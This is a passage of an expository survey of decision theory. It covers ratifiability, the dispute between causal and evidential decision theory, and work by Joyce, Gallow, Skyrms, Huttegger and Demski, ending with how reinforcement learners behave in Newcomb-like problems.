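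In a 2008 paper, Frank Arntzenius agrees with Joyce about the equilibrium but not about regret. He counts foreseen regret against an act, so he can't say that Mary may simply pick either act. He identifies mixed acts with states of belief, so if you act while 32% confident that you will shoot and 68% confident that you will refrain, you perform a mixed act with those probabilities. On his view, an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium and performs the mixed act.

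It isn't clear that this removes the regret. Mary still ends up either shooting or not, and if she shoots, she has the same evidence about the lesion as before. The mixed act is worth 0 only if the lesion doesn't influence whether she ends up shooting. If the lesion makes shooting more likely, as in Egan's story, and two thirds of those who end up shooting still have it, the mixed act is worth 0.32 × −16.7, or about −5.4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

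### Degrees of ratifiability

Joyce's permissiveness is harder to accept in a version of the Damascus story where Death's book is right about 99% of the people who go to Aleppo but only 60% of those who stay in Damascus. The man reaches equilibrium when he is about 83% confident that he will stay. He then considers the book equally likely to name either city, so the two acts tie and Joyce allows him to go to Aleppo, even though 40% of those who stay survive and only 1% of those who leave do.

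J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, in papers of 2020 and 2022, proposed that ratifiability comes in degrees. With two options, A's degree is

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

and the rational choice is the act with the higher degree. For the man in Damascus, staying scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and leaving scores 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so he should stay. For Mary, shooting scores −16.7 and refraining −7.9, so she should refrain, as Egan thinks. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000. Neither of Mary's acts is ratifiable, but on this view choosing the less unratifiable one is rational.

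Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to perform and that has better prospects than any alternative. For example, suppose that A is worth 10 and B 9 if the agent will do A, and that A is worth 0 and B 5 if she will do B. Both acts are ratifiable, but A's degree of ratifiability is 1 and B's is 5, so the rule requires B. If she is certain that she will do A, she expects 10 from it and only 9 from B, but A is still irrational under the rule. Supporters could say that her certainty shouldn't affect what she ought to do, but it is strange to criticize someone for knowingly taking the better option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Rhys Borchert and Spencer (2024) add that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

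### The price of stable advice

Degrees of ratifiability attract people because the advice doesn't change as you make up your mind. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls a decision theory stable if it ranks your options using only the worth of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, so that how likely you think you are to choose each act makes no difference. EDT is stable in this sense, but orthodox CDT isn't. Gallow objects that CDT can permit an act and withdraw the permission as soon as you use it, which is "not a genuine permission".

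But stability requires giving up Savage's sure-thing principle. In Gallow's causal version, if your choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and acts A and B are equally rational if E is false, then you can compare A and B solely on the supposition that E is true.

Mary's case shows how degrees of ratifiability conflict with the sure-thing principle. Suppose that her gun may already be jammed, in which case the outcome is worth 0 whether or not she pulls the trigger. Her choice has no effect on the jam, but people who shoot tend to neglect their guns, so the probability of a jam is 0.6 given that she shoots and 0 given that she refrains. If the gun isn't jammed, everything is as before. Shooting now scores 0.4 × −16.7, or about −6.7, while refraining still scores −7.9, so the rule recommends shooting. But both acts have the same outcome if the gun is jammed, and the rule recommends refraining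 if it isn't, so by the sure-thing principle the rule should still recommend refraining when the gun may be jammed.

Gallow proves that the conflict is general, given two modest assumptions. The first is that an act is irrational if it always yields less than some amount and every alternative always yields more than that amount. The second is that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a known one. The proof starts from a symmetric unstable problem, in which each act is worth 0 given that you choose it and 1 given that you choose the other. Under a stable theory, the two acts must tie. Now add a 10% chance, whichever act you choose, of a state in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. By the sure-thing principle, A is now better. Given that you choose A, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9; given that you choose B, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

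The jammed gun shows why this leads to a contradiction. Adding states in which every act has the same outcome can stretch or shrink the gap between the acts under either supposition, but by the sure-thing principle, it can't change their ranking. Adding the same amount to both acts under a supposition also leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting 0.1 from both 0.1 and 0.9 and then multiplying by 1.25 gives 0 and 1, which is the symmetric problem again, where A and B have to tie.

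Gallow concludes that people who want stability should give up the sure-thing principle. Arntzenius's theory counts as stable, so it violates the principle. Joyce's theory doesn't count as stable, because its advice can depend on where deliberation starts, but Gallow notes that it violates the principle too.

Orthodox CDT, which Armendt defends, keeps the principle, but Gallow also has a case that is awkward for it. You choose among three doors, and a predictor is certain to have foreseen your choice. Door P pays $100 and door X costs you $100. Door Q pays $101 if the predictor foresaw that you would choose X, and nothing otherwise. P is the only ratifiable choice. Yet if you are more than about 99% sure that you will choose X, orthodox CDT requires you to choose Q, and you will get nothing. Armendt can reply that a sensible person would hardly be so sure of choosing the worst door, and that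 a little more deliberation would lead her to P. But if she has to choose before deliberating further, his theory requires Q.

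## Whether knowing your own choice makes the two theories agree

Under Jeffrey's rule, you compare acts while supposing that you have made a final decision, so you learn nothing new from the act itself. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent doesn't need this supposition. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, she already learns nothing new from her act, and by plain EDT she should already take both boxes.

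### The tickle defense

Fisher's hypothetical gene presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and a smoker can notice what she wants. Suppose that 90% of smokers with the bad form of the gene and 50% of those with the good form strongly want to continue, and that the gene doesn't otherwise influence what they do. With the rest of Jeffrey's figures as before, a smoker who notices this desire has about a 9.3% chance of cancer whether she then continues or quits, so quitting would bring no good news about her risk.

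Philosophers call a signal of this kind a tickle. In an example for Newcomb's problem from Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), your left little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once you have checked your finger, taking one box gives you no further evidence about the money. Few people have such a signal, so Eells proposed one that a rational agent always has, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle.

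As Armendt explains in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells's defense assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this. Any common cause of her choice and the prediction must then influence the choice through her beliefs and desires. Since she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Sobel quotes Eells's conclusion that EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions" to an agent who monitors her deliberation properly. Eells at first also assumed that the common cause screens off its effects from each other, but Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

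The argument leaves open which beliefs and desires the agent is supposed to know. Someone who follows EDT starts out wanting one box. She notices this, infers that the million is probably there whatever she does, and now wants both. She can notice this new desire too. Skyrms examined what she could know in advance about where this process ends, and both he and Huttegger modeled it step by step.

### Knowing that you will maximize

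Skyrms proved what he called the ratifiability lemma. It concerns an agent who is about to receive one of finitely many pieces of information, after which she will update her beliefs and choose an act with the highest causal expected utility. She knows all this now, and she knows which act she would choose after each piece of information, including how she would break ties. She is then already certain to choose an act that is ratifiable by her present beliefs. The information can come from thinking alone, without an experiment.

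To see why, take any act A that she might choose. Certain pieces of information would lead her to choose A, and given each of them, A has the highest causal expected utility. Learning only that she will choose A amounts to learning that she will receive one of those pieces. Each act's expected utility given that fact is a weighted average of its expected utilities given each piece, and the weights are the same for every act, so A still has the highest. Hence U(A | A) is at least U(B | A) for every alternative B.

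In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an agent with this self-knowledge is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Her probability of one-boxing is 0, which leaves V(one box) undefined, so V and U can't conflict for her.

This agreement is weaker than the one Eells wanted. The lemma assumes that the agent maximizes *causal* expected utility, so it describes what a two-boxer who knows herself will believe. Someone who is sure that she will follow EDT and take one box knows her own choice equally well. For her, V(two boxes) is the undefined value, and the lemma gives her no reason to change her mind.

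The economist Robert Aumann had used the same reasoning in 1987 to show that players are in a correlated equilibrium if they have common knowledge that they all maximize expected utility. In a correlated equilibrium, no player who privately learned what she was about to do would gain by switching. Skyrms points out that the key step is each player's certainty that she will choose a ratifiable act.

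### The Mean Demon and the Nice Demon

Skyrms tests the lemma's assumptions on two demons, each of which predicts your act perfectly and arranges the payoffs beforehand.

| | Mean Demon foresaw act 1 | Mean Demon foresaw act 2 | Nice Demon foresaw act 1 | Nice Demon foresaw act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose act 1 | −50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| You choose act 2 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 2 |

Against the Mean Demon, as in Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. An agent with the self-knowledge that the lemma requires would be certain of choosing a ratifiable act, so no agent can have that self-knowledge here. An agent who doesn't know how she would break ties can still know that she will maximize expected utility, but only if her probability for act 1 is exactly 2/3. Both acts then have an expected utility of −33.3, so she will maximize expected utility whichever she chooses.

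With the Nice Demon, both acts are ratifiable, and the two theories can disagree up to the moment of choice. Suppose the agent is at first 90% sure that she will choose act 1. Because the demon never errs, V is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, so EDT favors act 2. But U is 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, so CDT favors act 1. As she becomes surer that she will choose act 1, U rises toward 1 for act 1 and falls toward 0 for act 2, while V stays the same for both.

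Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously will bring V and U together from every coherent starting point. (He compares them in the limit, because V for the rejected act is undefined once the agent is certain of her choice.) The agent begins with probability 0 that the demon's prediction and her act will differ, and coherence prevents deliberation from raising it. Otherwise, a bettor could buy a bet on a mismatch from her for nothing and later sell it back to her at a positive price. So a match remains certain given either act, and V stays at 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. U ends at 1 and 0 if she settles on act 1, and at 0 and 2 if she settles on act 2, so it differs from V for the act she rejects.

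The theorem shows that the two theories do not come to agree from some starting beliefs. Skyrms grants in a note that a defender of Eells might refuse to let rational agents start from such beliefs. That would mean forbidding certainty that one's act and the prediction match. Jeffrey would have had little objection to this restriction, since he already found such a perfect correlation hard to believe.

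### Deliberation that stalls

In 1982, Skyrms made another objection that applies even when the predictor is fallible. Huttegger reconstructs it in detail. Let x be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. At each moment, x moves toward whichever act has the higher V. The difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act, as Eells and Jeffrey expected.

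Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly divided. One-boxing has the higher V as long as the gap is more than a thousandth, so from an even start she moves toward one-boxing. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is a thousandth and the two acts tie. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays about 99.97% sure that she will take one box and, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she was more than about 99.97% sure of it at the start.

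Eells replied in 1984 by giving the agent a sense of urgency that ends her indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT, so Eells had in effect devised a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent to take both boxes.

Huttegger's own repair changes the assumption about the gap. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends on how certain the agent is, so it stops shrinking when her certainty stops growing. Huttegger lets it shrink for as long as she deliberates, much as it does in Jeffrey's urn. A tie between the acts then gives her no reason to stop deliberating, because she has more to learn about herself as long as her act is still correlated with the money.

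In the simplest version of Huttegger's model, the probability of the million given two-boxing is y and the probability given one-boxing is 1 − y. Suppose y starts at 0.1. One-boxing has the higher V until y reaches 0.4995, so the agent leans toward one box at first. But y keeps rising toward 0.5, where her act would carry no evidence about the million. Once y passes 0.4995, she starts to favor two-boxing, and she finishes certain that she will take both boxes. She then gives the million a probability of one half, which is an odd result that comes from tying the two probabilities together. When Huttegger lets them vary separately, she can end up sure that the opaque box is empty.

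The model shows that an agent who follows EDT will take both boxes if the correlation between her choice and the prediction fades. It doesn't show that the correlation will fade, and Huttegger says it sometimes won't. If she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she chooses, knowing her own beliefs and desires won't remove the correlation, and she may take one box. Huttegger says such an agent fails to act "with integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of one's beliefs, one's utilities and a decision rule one accepts. She suspects that something else influences her choice, like the prisoner who expects to slip when his clone does.

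With Newcomb's payoffs this exception is wide, because the predictor needs only a slight advantage over the agent's knowledge of herself.

Lewis granted that the tickle defense rules out Newcomb problems for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal relationship. That is a fair defense of idealizing, but even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires perfectly can doubt that they alone determine her choice, and a predictor's long record of success would give her reason to.

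### Agents that know their own strategy

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski reached ratifiability by a different route. In mid-2017 he began a series of posts, *CDT=EDT?*, examining his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causation. He started partly from a problem he set out in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, which was designed to block the tickle defense.

Some robots enjoy smoking and others don't, and a hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. Each robot uses its utility function to rank its acts but has no beliefs about which function it has, so it can learn its type only from what it does. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking and loses 100 if it is destroyed. Smoking doesn't affect whom the hunter destroys, so a smoke-lover is better off by 10 if it smokes, and a smoke-lover that follows CDT will smoke. A smoke-lover that follows EDT hardly ever smokes,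 because smoking would be evidence that the hunter is coming.

A reader, Johannes Treutlein, replied with a variant that counts against CDT. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is going to destroy and −90 to one that will survive, because smoking makes it ill afterward. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots never want to smoke. If a smoke-lover thinks there is an even chance that it is a smoke-lover, its causal expected utility for smoking is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so under CDT it abstains. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes, it will be destroyed and g
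ain 10.

Demski wanted to use the evidence in a choice without mistaking it for influence, and proposed that the chosen act a* should satisfy

a* = argmax E(U | do(A = a)), with beliefs conditional on A = a*

where argmax picks the act a with the highest value, and do(A = a) means setting the act to a by intervention, so that the change carries no evidence about its causes. In Treutlein's variant, both smoking and abstaining satisfy the condition. Demski soon recognized that he had reinvented ratifiability, in the form that Skyrms had given it.

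Like Harper, he used mixed acts for problems where no single act qualifies. If the agent can choose any probabilities for its acts, a fixed-point theorem used in game theory guarantees that some choice is stable.

Demski then applied the same self-knowledge requirement to EDT. His agent knows the probabilities with which it will act, and it occasionally explores by picking an act at random, so every act has a nonzero probability and V is always defined. If only the strategy and the random bits determine the act, then knowing the strategy screens off the act from everything that influenced the strategy, so V and U coincide.

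Suppose the other prisoner in Jeffrey's example is a copy of the agent that uses different random bits, and both confess except for a 1% chance that each stays silent to explore. The agent knows the copy's strategy because it knows its own, so the probability that the copy confesses is 0.99 whatever the agent does. Confessing is worth −3.96 and silence −9.91. If both instead stayed silent 99% of the time, confessing would be worth −0.04 and silence −1.09, so near-certain silence would not be stable. EDT therefore leads the agent to betray its copy, and to two-box against a predictor who can't foresee the random bits.

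Exploration serves the same purpose here as slips did for Jeffrey, and it has the same weakness. If the predictor can foresee the random bits, the act is again evidence of the prediction, just as van Fraassen's prisoner learns about the clone from his own slip. An EDT agent then takes one box, while a CDT agent takes both.

An evidentialist can also object that the agent should compare whole strategies. If both copies nearly always keep silent, each serves about one year, and if both nearly always confess, each serves about four. A strategy of silence is therefore much better news. Demski acknowledges that choosing strategies by their V would undo his result. He answers that an agent that already knows its strategy gives the other strategies probability zero, so it can't condition on them. As with Skyrms's lemma, the agreement depends on leaving the alternative without a value.

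Demski proposed a rule, which he called the Law of Logical Causality, to make CDT agree with EDT when predictors can foresee everything. Under this rule, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it assigns to that act. A CDT agent would then treat a perfect prediction as an effect of its choice, and take one box.

A commenter asked how the law would apply to Troll Bridge, a problem due to Sam Eisenstat. In this problem, a troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it and the system of arithmetic the agent reasons in is inconsistent. The agent concludes that its crossing would show the system to be inconsistent, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe. Demski agreed that under his law the agent would treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its own act, and that this seems to cause problems for the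 agent.

Demski himself found the assumption of implementability "the hardest one to swallow." *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) explains it as the assumption that when an agent randomizes, nothing except its decision to use that strategy influences the outcome. Demski also argued from learning that CDT and EDT should be treated as one theory. In Matching Pennies against an opponent who sees your move first, a CDT agent can go on expecting 1/2 from each round while always getting 0, and would turn down a safe 1/4 to keep playing. An EDT agent expects 0 and takes the 1/4. Demski argued that an agent shouldn't hold causal expectations that experience keeps correcting. He noted that this constrains only expectations about acts the agent goes on taking, since experience can't correct a belief about an act the agent never tries.

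Demski eventually moved away from the view because of acts with probability zero. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, from early 2019, he considers a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, who lets you see the large box full only if you are going to leave the small one. However much an agent explores, it never observes what happens when it sees the large box full and takes both boxes. Demski suggested a broader framework in which the agent allows that it may be inside the predictor's simulation. He hoped this would also unify CDT and EDT with updateless decision theory, on which you follow the policy that looked best before you observed anything. In a note at the top of the post, he says he no longer endorses this direction but stands by most of the specific observations.

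### Agents that learn by trial and error

For one common kind of learning program, ratifiability follows from how it learns. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward from each action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and adjusts the estimates as rewards come in. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such learners where rewards depend on the learner's policy (its probabilities of taking each action) as well as on the action it takes. They proved that if the policy settles down and the estimates become accurate, the final policy must be ratifiable. If some other action were better given that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its policy.

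In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p finds 10 in the opaque box with probability p and nothing otherwise, and taking both boxes always adds 5. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box, for an average of 10. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one, so the learner can settle only on always taking both, which yields 5, the lowest average available.

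The result depends on the predictor forecasting the learner's policy. If he instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, including the random ones, one-boxing has the higher average reward, and a learner of this kind will come to prefer it. Which theory the learner ends up resembling therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its random bits, as in Demski's argument.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learning program may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that strongly favors whichever city it currently estimates to be better can't do that, so it never settles. Bell and colleagues had more success with programs that randomize more gradually. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo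 two thirds of the time, which is also the best policy. In simulations, these programs reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Programs that assign values to whole policies usually converge instead on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that ranks its options by their worst-case expected value over a set of hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, it finds the optimal strategy of taking one box.
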